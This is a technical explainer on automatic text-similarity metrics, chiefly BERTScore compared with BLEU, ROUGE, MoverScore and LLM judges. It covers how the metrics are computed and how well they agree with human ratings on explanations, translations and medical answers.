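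BERTScore's lead was larger in a small study by Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*. They asked 85 people to explain three Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how some events or quantities influence others. A second group rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The researchers dropped the explanations on which raters were split, leaving 142. They used a top-rated explanation of each diagram as the reference. Spearman correlations with informativeness were 0.37 for BERTScore and 0.39 for BLEURT, against 0.29 for ROUGE-L, 0.13 for BLEU-4 and 0.09 for METEOR. Correlations with clarity were 0.33 for BERTScore and 0.21 for ROUGE-L.

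BERTScore did not lead on every diagram. On the second one, which had only 34 explanations, its correlation with informativeness was 0.21, compared with 0.28 for ROUGE-L and 0.25 for BLEU-1. People wrote all the explanations, so the study did not directly test the metrics on text from language models.

Two explanations from the study show what these correlations mean for a single text. Both explain a diagram about how harvests and subsidies affect the price of a product. One said that the harvest and the available subsidies determine the cost, and that the cost determines whether anyone buys the product. Raters gave it 7 for both informativeness and clarity. The other ended in "cost then buys??" and got 2 for informativeness and 1.5 for clarity. ROUGE-L scored the bad explanation higher, at 0.24 against 0.12 for the good one. BERTScore gave both 0.20, so it didn't favor the bad explanation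 but didn't separate the two either. BLEURT gave the good one 0.51 and the bad one 0.30.

Metrics and raters disagree partly because the raters disagree with each other. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In the Bayesian network study, it was 0.38 for informativeness and 0.32 for clarity, even after the researchers had removed the contested explanations. With ratings this noisy, no metric could reach a correlation near 1.

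### What improves an explanation and what improves its score

A metric is most useful to developers if its score rises when the explanations get better. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) provide a test of this in *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck*, using ECQA, a dataset of commonsense questions with human-written explanations. They had a large language model explain each answer, then trained a second, smaller system to rewrite the explanation, keeping only what supports the answer. They also trained a small model on ECQA's explanations. Three crowdworkers rated samples from 1 to 3 for sufficiency, which means how well the explanation says why the answer fits the question.

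| System | Average words | BLEU-4 | BERTScore | Sufficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, prompted | 27.5 | 3.15 | 84.38 | 2.02 | 1.73 |
| The same, rewritten | 15.5 | 2.78 | 85.02 | 2.17 | 2.59 |
| Small model trained on ECQA | 16.8 | 11.22 | 87.67 | 2.40 | 1.84 |

BLEU and BERTScore are on a scale of 0 to 100 here. Rewriting improved both human ratings. BERTScore rose slightly, in line with those ratings, but BLEU-4 fell.

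The model trained on ECQA has by far the highest BLEU and the highest BERTScore. Raters also preferred its explanations on sufficiency but found them much less concise than the rewritten ones. Li and colleagues suspect that models trained this way pick up phrases common in the dataset. In e-SNLI, a dataset of explanations for whether one sentence follows from another, the reference explanations tend to use the phrase "a paraphrase of". Copying such phrases increases overlap with the references without improving the explanation.

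The researchers also compared scores and ratings for individual ECQA explanations. BLEU and BERTScore both agreed well with the raters on grammar, but often not on sufficiency and conciseness. Raters approved of a noticeable share of the explanations with low BLEU scores. BERTScore reduced this problem but did not remove it, as one would expect if some of those explanations reworded the reference and others had different content. The paper doesn't separate the two groups, so the split is unknown.

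A model's score can also improve without people rating its explanations higher. In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared explanation models on e-SNLI whose BLEU scores ran from 19 to 29. Crowdworkers judged the correctness, grammar and use of common sense of explanations from seven of the models. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the models with the largest gaps in BLEU or BLEURT. The study collected 500 ratings per model before filtering, so it could have missed small differences, but a ten-point BLEU gap would normally count as a large improvement.

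The same study also included the human-written references, unlabeled, and they ranked in the lower half on all four questions, though the difference from the models was not significant. A low similarity score is usually read as a sign of lower quality, but that reading fails if the models write explanations as good as the references.

### Paragraph-long answers

Explanations in these studies were mostly a sentence or two. Language models now write answers of a paragraph or more, and there the value of a similarity score depends heavily on the type of question. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, collected answers from seven language models, most of them small ones from 2023 and 2024, and had people rate 2,079 of the answers for correctness and informativeness. They used three datasets:

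- WikiEval has factual questions about Wikipedia pages.
- ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, where a good answer has to cover several readings.
- ANTIQUE has open questions that people posted on Yahoo! Answers. Most ask for reasons, instructions or evidence, and some for personal experience or opinion.

The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ratings, averaged over the seven models. The last column is for GPT-4o as a judge with detailed instructions.

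| Dataset | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiEval | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| ASQA | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| ANTIQUE | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

Both similarity metrics did well on WikiEval, where a question has one correct answer, and even beat the judge. But neither had any useful relation to the ratings on ANTIQUE, where many different answers are good. (The paper's "average" row for ANTIQUE is lower still, −0.08 for ROUGE-L and −0.24 for BERTScore, and is not the mean of the rows above it.) BERTScore was not consistently better than ROUGE-L. If the trouble on ANTIQUE were mainly wording, BERTScore should have done better there. It didn't, which suggests the answers differ from the references in content.

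Xian and colleagues also divided the answers into five groups by length. Both ROUGE-L and BERTScore scores fell as the answers got longer. The arithmetic above explains the drop in ROUGE-L. BERTScore has a milder version of the same problem because its precision averages over every token of the candidate, including those with no good match in a short reference.

The same effect appears in Seth, Beheshti and colleagues (2026), *CRISS*, which evaluates a chatbot for cancer registrars, the specialists who code patient records for cancer statistics. They put 208 questions to 22 model configurations. The reference answers were concise, while the chatbot explained which coding rule applied and why. ROUGE scores were very low, with ROUGE-1 averaging about 0.10 on easy questions and 0.18 on hard ones. The researchers say this is because a correct explanation earns no credit if it isn't in the reference,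 so they put more weight on BERTScore. They did not test this account, for instance by cutting the answers down to the reference's length and scoring them again, but long answers have to score low against short references.

Putting more weight on BERTScore did not solve the problem. Average BERTScore rose with difficulty, from 0.507 on easy questions to 0.517 on medium ones and 0.579 on hard ones. Ratings from the two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell. On a scale of 1 to 5, the best configuration got 4.39 on easy questions and 2.94 on hard ones. For more than half of the hard answers, both judges agreed that an error could cause real harm in a registry. BERTScore may have risen because references for hard cases are longer, which would raise the highest score an answer can reach. There were no human ratings to settle the disagreement between BERTScore and the judges.

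*CRISS* also shows how a similarity score can penalize caution. Proprietary models hedged, asked for more information or declined to give a code in 23.1% of their answers, compared with 15.3% for open-weight models with the same access to the coding manuals. The proprietary models also had a lower average BERTScore, 0.540 compared with 0.580. When a record is ambiguous, asking for the pathology report may be the best response, but it has little in common with a reference that states a code.

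### A rationale score in a medical competition

Despite these results, BERTScore still has a place in official rankings. The ClinicalSkillQA 2026 shared task, a competition in which several teams work on the same problem, gave models four or six shuffled frames from a video of an emergency procedure such as cardiopulmonary resuscitation. The model had to put the frames in order and write a rationale for the order. According to Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), *Overview of the ClinicalSkillQA 2026 Shared Task*, the final score was

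$$S = 100\,\big[0.8\,(0.7\,T + 0.3\,P) + 0.2\,B\big]$$

where *T* is the share of sequences in exactly the right order, *P* the share of neighboring pairs in the right relative order, and *B* the average BERTScore F1 between each rationale and a reference. The organizers chose BERTScore because different explanations may use different wording for the same clinical operation, stage of the procedure or visual evidence. This is a sound reason for preferring it to ROUGE, and it covers only the case of the same content in another form.

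Four of the seven teams show how loosely the rationale score followed the order that the rationale was supposed to explain.

| Team | Exact order | Pairs in order | BERTScore F1 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZZUNLP | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 71.43 |
| qqpprun | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 63.88 |
| nance | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 56.62 |
| zhekun | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 28.71 |

The team zhekun got the full order right 3% of the time, so nearly all its rationales accompanied a wrong sequence. Those rationales still had an average BERTScore of 0.74, well above that of the second-placed team, which ordered 58% of the sequences correctly. They earned zhekun about 14.8 of its 28.7 points. Another team, DLNLP, built two versions of its system, and the one that ordered frames better had the lower BERTScore, 0.57 against 0.74.

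Huang and colleagues see the rationale score and the ordering scores as complementary, since a system can write a clinically plausible explanation without finding the right order. They acknowledge that BERTScore may not fully reflect clinical correctness or whether the rationale fits the images. The rationale score has a weight of 20%, so it could not lift a weak system to the top of this ranking. But a medical student who read one of those rationales would get a fluent justification for doing the steps in the wrong order.

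### Does the rationale support the answer?

None of these scores measures whether a rationale supports its answer. In the divisibility example, the rationale with the missing step had a ROUGE-1 of 0.77 although its conclusion doesn't follow, while the sound multiplication argument had 0.28. To tell them apart, a measure has to check whether the rationale supports the answer, rather than how closely it matches a reference rationale.

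Two measures directly test the relation between a rationale and its answer. REV, which Hanjie Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures how much a rationale helps a model predict the answer. Its baseline is a sentence that merely combines the question and the answer, such as "126 is divisible by 6". One model predicts the answer from the baseline alone and another from the baseline plus the rationale. The score is the gain in the log-probability of the answer, so a rationale that only repeats the answer should score about 0. RORA, published by Zhengping Jiang and colleagues in 2024, is designed for rationales whose wording gives the answer away without supplying a reason. It identifies the words that leak the answer, generates versions of the rationale in which those words point to a different answer, and trains the predicting model to rely on them less. Neither measure penalizes a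 rationale for using a different argument from a reference. But both depend on what the predicting model can learn to use, and a false statement that points to the right answer can still raise the score.

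## How does BERTScore compare meaning instead of wording?

BERTScore keeps ROUGE-1's precision, recall and F1 but scores how similar each pair of tokens is instead of requiring an exact match, so "MI" can get partial credit against "myocardial infarction". It measures similarity using an encoder, a language model that turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The metric is named after BERT, an encoder that Google researchers published in 2018.

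### Turning both texts into vectors

BERTScore first splits both texts into word pieces, or tokens. It keeps common words whole and breaks any word missing from the encoder's vocabulary into shorter strings that the vocabulary contains. For example, "patient" would be one token, while "myocardial" might become three, "my", "oca" and "rdial".

The program then runs the two texts through the encoder separately. BERT's developers trained the model on a large body of ordinary text by hiding some words and having it predict them. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and the larger has 24. Each layer updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens in the same text. The resulting vector, called a contextual embedding, depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets a different vector in a sentence about a river than in one about a loan.

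Words that fit the same contexts tend to get similar vectors, which is why "foreign" can match "imported". Unlike a learned metric such as BLEURT, BERTScore needs no human ratings of answers. Each layer of the model produces its own set of vectors, and BERTScore uses those from one layer, set in advance by the user or the software's defaults.

### Matching tokens and averaging

The program compares each reference token with each candidate token by cosine similarity:

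$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{a} \rVert\, \lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. BERTScore then uses greedy matching, which pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, regardless of position or how many other tokens are already paired with it.

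Finally, the program averages the best similarities. Write $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the vectors of the |x| reference tokens and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ for those of the |x̂| candidate tokens. Then

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j} \cos(\mathbf{x}_i, \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j} \max_{i} \cos(\mathbf{x}_i, \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall *R* averages over the reference and falls when the candidate leaves something out, while precision *P* averages over the candidate and falls when it adds something the reference lacks. If the similarity were 1 for identical words and 0 for all others, these formulas would give ROUGE-1 without its clipping.

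BERTScore requires a modest amount of extra computation. Zhang and colleagues used it to score a test set of 2,998 translated sentences in 15.6 seconds on a single graphics card, while a standard BLEU program took 5.4 seconds.

### The heart attack answer, scored by hand

In the earlier heart attack example, reduced to the diagnosis, the reference is "myocardial infarction", the correct answer is "MI" and the wrong answer is "cerebral infarction". The similarities below are invented, and each word counts as one token to keep the arithmetic short. "Infarction" scores 0.95 against itself instead of 1 because the word before it differs between the reference and the wrong answer.

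| Candidate token | myocardial | infarction |
|---|---|---|
| MI | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| cerebral | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| infarction | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The answer "MI" is a single token, so both reference tokens match to it, and recall is (0.70 + 0.80)/2 = 0.75. "MI" is most similar to "infarction", so precision is 0.80. F1 is 2·0.80·0.75/(0.80 + 0.75) = 0.77.

For "cerebral infarction", the best matches are 0.65 and 0.95 in both directions. Precision, recall and F1 are therefore all 0.80.

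Unlike ROUGE-1, BERTScore gives the correct answer substantial credit here, but the wrong one still scores 0.03 higher. Another encoder could reverse the order, because the formulas don't give the difference between a heart and a brain more weight than the word the two diagnoses share.

The two answers are even harder for BERTScore to separate when they are full sentences. Suppose the opening words "the patient had a" (or "an") match at 0.95 each. "The patient had an MI" then has a recall of 0.88, a precision of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.90. "The patient had a cerebral infarction" also has an F1 of 0.90. ROUGE-1 gave the first sentence 0.55 and the second 0.83.

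### Giving rare words more weight

BERTScore has an optional setting that weights each token by its inverse document frequency (idf), a measure of how rare it is. If *M* is the number of references in the test set and $M_w$ the number that contain token *w*, then

$$\text{idf}(w) = \log\frac{M}{M_w}, \qquad R_{\text{idf}} = \frac{\sum_i \text{idf}(x_i)\,\max_j \cos(\mathbf{x}_i, \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j)}{\sum_i \text{idf}(x_i)}$$

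and likewise for precision. The program adds 1 to the counts so that a token found in no reference doesn't get an infinite weight.

A word that occurs in every reference has a weight of log 1 = 0. If every reference in a test set begins with "the patient had", those words don't count toward the score. This removes most of the padding from the example above.

Inverse document frequency (idf) weighting, which counts rare words more heavily, can still leave a right and a wrong diagnosis tied. Suppose the reference is "myocardial infarction", and 100 of 1,000 references contain "infarction", 50 contain "cerebral" and 20 contain "myocardial". With natural logarithms, the weights are 2.3, 3.0 and 3.9. When only the diagnosis is scored, the correct answer "MI" keeps its F1 of 0.77, while the wrong answer "cerebral infarction" drops from 0.80 to 0.77 because the word it copied, "infarction", is the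 most common of the three.

Zhang and colleagues found that idf weighting clearly improved results on image captions but made little or no difference on translations, and they ran most of their experiments without it. The weights are calculated from the references in one test set, so the same answer with the same reference can score differently in another test set.

### Paraphrases that BERTScore caught and missed

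Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 German-to-English translations by similarity to their references, once by human ratings, once by BERTScore and once by BLEU. Rank 1 is the most similar. The table shows four of the translations they picked because the rankings disagreed strongly, so these are not typical cases.

| Reference | Translation | Human rank | BERTScore rank | BLEU rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
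| Hewlett-Packard to cut up to 30,000 jobs | Hewlett-Packard will reduce jobs up to 30.000 | 119 | 39 | 441 |
| There are, indeed, multiple variables at play. | In fact, several variables play a role. | 30 | 446 | 552 |
| Currently the majority of staff are men. | At the moment the men predominate among the staff. | 77 | 525 | 553 |
| One was a man of about 5ft 11in tall. | One of the men was about 1,80 metres in size. | 124 | 551 | 528 |

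In the first pair, BERTScore matched "cut" with "reduce" and handled the new word order. The second and third translations are good paraphrases, but BERTScore ranked them near the bottom. Token matching works best when a paraphrase swaps words one for one, and these translations reword the whole sentence, so few of their tokens have a close counterpart in the reference. For example, "The majority of staff are men" has no single word that corresponds to "predominate".

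The last pair, "5ft 11in" and "1,80 metres", fails instead because recognising them as the same height takes a unit conversion rather than a similar context. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) studied 24 embedding models and found that the similarity of two physical measurements depends strongly on how alike the strings look. Recalibrating the scores did little to fix this.

### What context adds to an abbreviation

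The words around an ambiguous abbreviation can show which meaning applies. An encoder that processes "the ECG confirmed an MI" can use "ECG" to place "MI" nearer to heart attacks than to mitral insufficiency. Older word embeddings could not do this because they gave a word the same vector in every sentence. In one example from *Exploiting Task-Oriented Resources to Learn Word Embeddings for Clinical Abbreviation Expansion* (2018), "CHF" was more similar to "chronic heart failure" (0.621) than to "congestive heart failure" (0.595), its usual meaning in clinical notes, so the researchers had to add a separate rating of how common each expansion is.

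BERTScore encodes the candidate without the question, so a short answer may have no context. If the whole answer is "MI", the encoder's only input is those two letters. Adding the question to both the candidate and the reference would supply context, but the repeated question would match almost perfectly and raise the scores of right and wrong answers alike.

Even with a sentence for context, the encoder needs to have been trained on enough examples of an abbreviation to interpret it. *ABB-BERT* (2022) put short forms into the test sentences of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and BERT's results fell markedly on most of the tasks. Training on medical text helps with medical acronyms. A 2021 study, *Automatically disambiguating medical acronyms with ontology-aware deep learning*, found that ClinicalBERT, a version of BERT trained on clinical notes, was significantly better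 than the original at identifying what an acronym stood for.

In the same study, the researchers predicted an acronym's meaning better from the vector of a special token that represents the whole sentence than from the acronym's own vector. At least in that setup, the acronym's own vector had not absorbed all the relevant context. This is a concern for BERTScore, which relies on individual token vectors.

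### Measured similarities of medical terms

Published figures suggest that the choice of encoder can decide whether an abbreviation earns any credit. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) compared two general-purpose models and one medical model, each of which turns a whole string into one vector. The table gives the cosine similarity between each abbreviation and its expansion.

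| Abbreviation | all-MiniLM | all-mpnet | embeddinggemma-300m-medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIST (gastrointestinal stromal tumor) | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| RCC (renal cell carcinoma) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| CHF (heart failure) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.74 |

These similarities compare single vectors for terms with no sentence around them, so they are not BERTScore similarities. The general-purpose models gave the abbreviations and their meanings similarities almost as low as one would expect for unrelated terms. But a high similarity such as 0.74 is useful only if the same model gives lower similarities to terms with different meanings.

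Schulz and Juric (2020), in *Can Embeddings Adequately Represent Medical Terminology?*, tested whether embedding models can tell medical synonyms from terms that are only spelled alike. They took pairs of synonyms from SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology with about 350,000 concepts, and matched the first term in each pair with the most similarly spelled term that was not a synonym. In the "easy" set, the synonyms had similar spellings, like "sacrum sprain" and "sacral sprain". In the "hard" set, they looked quite different, like "malaria" and "paludism".

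On pairs made from official names and their synonyms, BERT was right 67% of the time on the easy set and 50% on the hard one, no better than guessing. SciBERT, trained on scientific papers, did no better. On the hard sets, the contextual encoders tended to rate the look-alikes as closer than the true synonyms. Three doctors had no special trouble with the look-alikes.

Schulz and Juric blame the way contextual encoders build words from characters or pieces of words, which gives similarly spelled terms similar vectors, as with "cerebral infarction". The best model on the hard set, at 58.5%, was an older kind of word embedding trained partly on a medical thesaurus, which gave it direct information about which terms belong together. This is a harsh test of BERTScore, because the encoders date from 2020 or before and were given terms without surrounding sentences. Still, the results are a reason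 to check an encoder on a field's abbreviations and synonyms before relying on its scores.

### Languages with little training text

The encoder's training also limits BERTScore in some languages. Zhang and colleagues recommend a multilingual version of BERT for languages other than English and Chinese, but they note that its results are less stable for languages with little training text.

*Adapting Definition Modeling for New Languages* (Kazakouskaya, Mickus and Siewert, 2025) used that encoder to score machine-written dictionary definitions in Belarusian. A native speaker rated definitions of 77 words for how well they conveyed the meaning. BERTScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with these ratings, better than BLEU's 0.13 but well below the 0.40 of chrF++, a character metric that needs no encoder. This may be because the embeddings are weak, or because dictionary definitions often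 reuse the root of the word they define, which suits a character metric.

### Settings that change the score

A BERTScore depends on at least the encoder, the layer, whether idf weighting is used, and whether the study reports precision, recall or F1. For English, Zhang and colleagues recommend the 24-layer RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT. Researchers often follow this even for specialist text. *WILSON* (2026), for example, uses RoBERTa-large to score captions of pathology slides. *Scalable Scientific Interest Profiling Using Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses the smaller BERT and reports all three measures, while *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) uses DeBERTa-large without idf and reports only recall. Raw scores from different encoders are not comparable, partly because each encoder's scores fall within their own narrow range.

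The last layer is usually not the best. For each encoder, Zhang and colleagues chose the layer whose scores correlated best with human ratings of translations from 2016.

| Encoder | Layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | 12 | 9 |
| BERT, larger version | 24 | 18 |
| BERT, multilingual | 12 | 9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 17 |
| XLNet-large | 24 | 7 |

Across the encoders, the correlation with human ratings dropped clearly in the final layers, probably because these layers specialize more in predicting words, the encoder's training task, than in representing meaning. The recommended layers are tuned to translations into English, so another layer could be better for medical answers or long explanations. Anyone who uses a new encoder also has to choose a layer, ideally with a few hundred human ratings from their own task.

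The choice between precision and recall depends on which faults matter. Zhang and colleagues scored shortened versions of texts, which people had rated separately for meaning and grammar. Recall correlated better with the meaning ratings (0.64, against 0.36 for precision), and precision correlated better with the grammar ratings (0.47, against 0.29 for recall). Recall suits a test of whether an answer covers the reference, but it doesn't penalize extra detail, whether correct or invented. Zhang and colleagues generally recommend F1, which was the most reliable across translation tasks.

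BERT and RoBERTa process at most 512 tokens at a time, including a few special ones. The standard BERTScore program cuts off anything beyond that limit, so an error on the second page of an answer can't affect the score.

### Optimal matching

Greedy matching lets repeated words in an answer all match the same reference word, a problem much like the one that clipping prevents in BLEU. Suppose the answer is "infarction infarction", and each copy has the similarities from the invented table. Both candidate tokens match "infarction" in the reference at 0.95, so precision is 0.95. Recall is (0.60 + 0.95)/2 = 0.775. F1 is therefore 0.85, which is higher than the scores for "MI" and "cerebral infarction", even though the answer is nonsense.

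Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, close this loophole by matching all the tokens together. Each candidate token *i* holds a weight $f_i$, each reference token *j* has to receive a weight $g_j$, and both sets of weights add up to 1. The program looks for the cheapest way to move the weight from one text to the other:

$$\min_{F \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\, C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j F_{ij} = f_i, \quad \sum_i F_{ij} = g_j$$

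Here $F_{ij}$ is the weight that moves from token *i* to token *j*, and $C_{ij}$ is the distance between their vectors. A reference token can't receive more than its full weight, so the weight from the second "infarction" must go to "myocardial".

MoverScore uses straight-line distances and idf weights, but equal weights and the cosine similarities above are enough to show the effect of optimal matching. "Infarction infarction" falls from 0.85 to 0.775. "MI" splits its weight between the two reference tokens and scores 0.75. "Cerebral infarction" stays at 0.80. The repetition no longer scores highest, but the stroke answer still scores above the correct answer, "MI".

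In practice, BERTScore and MoverScore perform almost equally well. Zhao and colleagues tested both with the same layer of BERT on translations from four languages into English. BERTScore's F1 correlated slightly better with human ratings for two of the languages and MoverScore for the other two, and the correlations never differed by more than 0.005.

Zhang and colleagues ran their own comparison on seven languages and found no consistent gain from optimal matching. They also gave BERTScore the other features of MoverScore, including an encoder further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and vectors that combine several layers. These raised BERTScore's average correlation from 0.717 to 0.739. With those features in place, the choice of matching method changed the average by only 0.002. The quality of the vectors therefore seems to matter more than how they are matched,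 at least for single sentences of translated news.

### One vector for the whole text

A simpler method skips token matching, turns each text into a single vector and takes one cosine:

$$\text{similarity} = \cos\big(B(\text{candidate}),\ B(\text{reference})\big)$$

*B* is an encoder that outputs one vector per text, often by averaging its token vectors. Tavakolian and colleagues note that the result depends on the encoder, the layer, the normalization and the method of combining the token vectors.

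Using one vector per sentence can help with paraphrases that don't match word by word, such as the sentence about male staff, because "predominate" doesn't have to be paired with anything. But a single wrong word changes the vector of a long answer only slightly, and you can't tell from the score which token lowered it. Zhao and colleagues tested this approach on translations from seven languages. Its average correlation with human ratings was 0.667, compared with 0.743 for token matching with the same encoder. They suspect that reducing a sentence to one vector loses information. But their sentence vectors were weighted sums of BERT's token vectors, and models trained specifically to compare sentences could do better.

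An embedding model's training determines which texts it places close together. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) notes that a model trained to put paraphrases close together won't necessarily put a question close to its correct long answer, because the two use very different words. An evaluator without a reference answer therefore can't assume that an answer close to the question is a good one.

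## Does BERTScore agree with human raters more than BLEU and ROUGE do?

In most published comparisons, BERTScore agrees with human raters more closely than BLEU and ROUGE do. Its lead is most consistent on single translated sentences and less consistent on language models' answers. In some tests of question answering and summarization, ROUGE or METEOR does better.

### Translations and image captions

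Zhang and colleagues provided the first evidence by testing BERTScore on data from the 2018 WMT competition, which cover 149 systems and include human scores for single translations and for whole systems. The table gives the segment-level Kendall's *τ* for translations into English.

| Translated from | BLEU | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| Czech | 0.233 | 0.404 |
| Estonian | 0.285 | 0.397 |
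| Russian | 0.228 | 0.353 |
| Finnish | 0.154 | 0.296 |
| Turkish | 0.145 | 0.292 |
| Chinese | 0.178 | 0.264 |

For German, BERTScore ordered about 78 of every 100 pairs of translations the same way the raters did, compared with about 71 for BLEU. Averaged over the seven languages, *τ* was 0.37 for BERTScore and 0.23 for BLEU. BERTScore also agreed with raters more than BLEU did on all seven sets of translations from English.

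The choice of metric mattered much less for whole systems. Across the 16 German-to-English systems, the Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.971 for BLEU and 0.999 for BERTScore. Zhang and colleagues also simulated a developer choosing between systems. They made 10,000 artificial systems by mixing sentences from real ones, then checked how often each metric and the human raters picked the same best system from a random group of 100. For German, BERTScore matched the raters 82% of the time and BLEU 80%.

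Turkish to English was an exception, with 0.657 for BLEU and 0.499 for BERTScore F1, but only five systems took part, too few to show which metric is better. BERTScore with idf weighting got 0.826 on those five. On the artificial systems, F1 rose to 0.760, while the idf version fell to 0.453 and BLEU to 0.586.

The paper's other test used captions that twelve systems wrote for photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with about five human captions per photograph. Each system's human score was the share of its captions that people judged at least as good as a human caption. The table gives each metric's Pearson correlation with that score.

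| Metric | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BERTScore recall with idf weighting | 0.917 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.888 |
| METEOR | 0.606 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.322 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.090 |
| BLEU | −0.019 |
| BERTScore precision | −0.105 |

Here the choice between precision, recall and F1 mattered more than the choice between BERTScore and METEOR. F1, which the paper generally recommends, did worse than METEOR, probably because a good caption can mention a true detail, such as a dog's red collar, that none of the references includes. This lowers precision but not recall. With twelve systems the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between 0.888 and −0.105 is too wide to ignore. A researcher who picks the variant after seeing the human ratings can therefore make BERTScore look much better than it would on new data.

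### Medical answers from language models

Translations and captions are short and closely tied to a source. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) compared metrics with expert ratings on freer text, namely answers to patients' questions in English and Chinese. Many of the questions came with photographs of a wound or a skin problem. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Qwen-VL-Chat wrote the answers, except in the LiveQA dataset, which contains consumer health questions and system answers from a 2017 evaluation.

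Practicing doctors rated the overall quality of the English skin and wound answers. The LiveQA ratings came from the 2017 evaluation. For the Chinese answers, one rater with medical school training judged whether each answer was factually consistent with the references. The table gives the mean of the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations with these ratings for single answers. The BLEU row uses a variant for several references, and the last three rows show LLM judges that were given the references.

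| Metric | Skin, English | LiveQA, English | Wounds, English | Skin, Chinese | MedDialog, Chinese | Wounds, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| BLEU | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| BLEURT | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
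| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

BERTScore beat ROUGE-L and BLEU on all six sets, though on the Chinese wound answers it led BLEU by only 0.01 and fell behind ROUGE-2. It matched the LLM judges on LiveQA and beat all three on MedDialog, a set of questions to Chinese doctors online. On the wound answers it was far behind them in both languages. The judges' correlations stayed between 0.29 and 0.43, while BERTScore's ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, so its result on one medical dataset is a poor guide to its result on another. BLEURT was more erratic, with 0.37 on English skin questions and 0.08 on LiveQA.

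The same study measured how often each metric matched the raters' verdict (win, loss or tie) when two systems answered the same question. On LiveQA, BERTScore matched 29% of the verdicts and GPT-4o matched 65%, although their correlations were almost equal. The team counted two BERTScores as a tie if they differed by less than 0.05. Different answers often get BERTScores that close, so this threshold probably turned many real differences into ties. A metric that ranks answers about as well as a judge can therefore still be of little use for picking the better of two answers, unless the tie threshold suits its range of scores.

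LLM judges were much further ahead in a study of answers about rare diseases. Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, asked seven models 25 questions about disorders of the lymphatic system. Three specialists rated the accuracy of the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-4's answers had the highest average, 4.77, so the team used them as references and scored the other 150 answers against them.

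| Metric or judge | Spearman correlation with the specialists |
|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.240 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.325 |
| BLEU | 0.361 |
| BERTScore | 0.406 |
| Four open-weight judges | 0.506 to 0.608 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.727 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.758 |

BERTScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.045 higher than BLEU's, which is too small a difference to rank them from 150 answers. The gap between BERTScore and the best judge is more than seven times as large. GPT-4 had an advantage because it compared answers with references it had written itself. Without any reference, its correlation was still 0.66 or 0.69 (the paper gives both figures).

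The paper also reports that the similarity metrics ranked the six remaining models differently from the specialists, though the rankings were not far apart. Judging by the published averages, BERTScore put 10 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order as the specialists, reversed 2 and tied on 3. ROUGE-L got 11 right, reversed 3 and tied on 1. BERTScore's small lead on single answers therefore disappeared when the metrics were used to rank whole models.

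Zhao and colleagues suspect that general-purpose embeddings represent the concepts of rare diseases poorly. Adapting a metric to its field can help. In *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models*, Tie, Shin and colleagues (2023) compared 30 metrics with a physician's ratings of model-written conclusions for PET scans, a kind of whole-body imaging. ROUGE-L had a Spearman correlation of 0.398 with the ratings, and BERTScore did not correlate strongly either. BARTScore, which uses the probability a language model assigns to a text, had a correlation of 0.474, which rose to 0.568 after the team trained its underlying model on PET reports.

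### Where ROUGE and METEOR do as well or better

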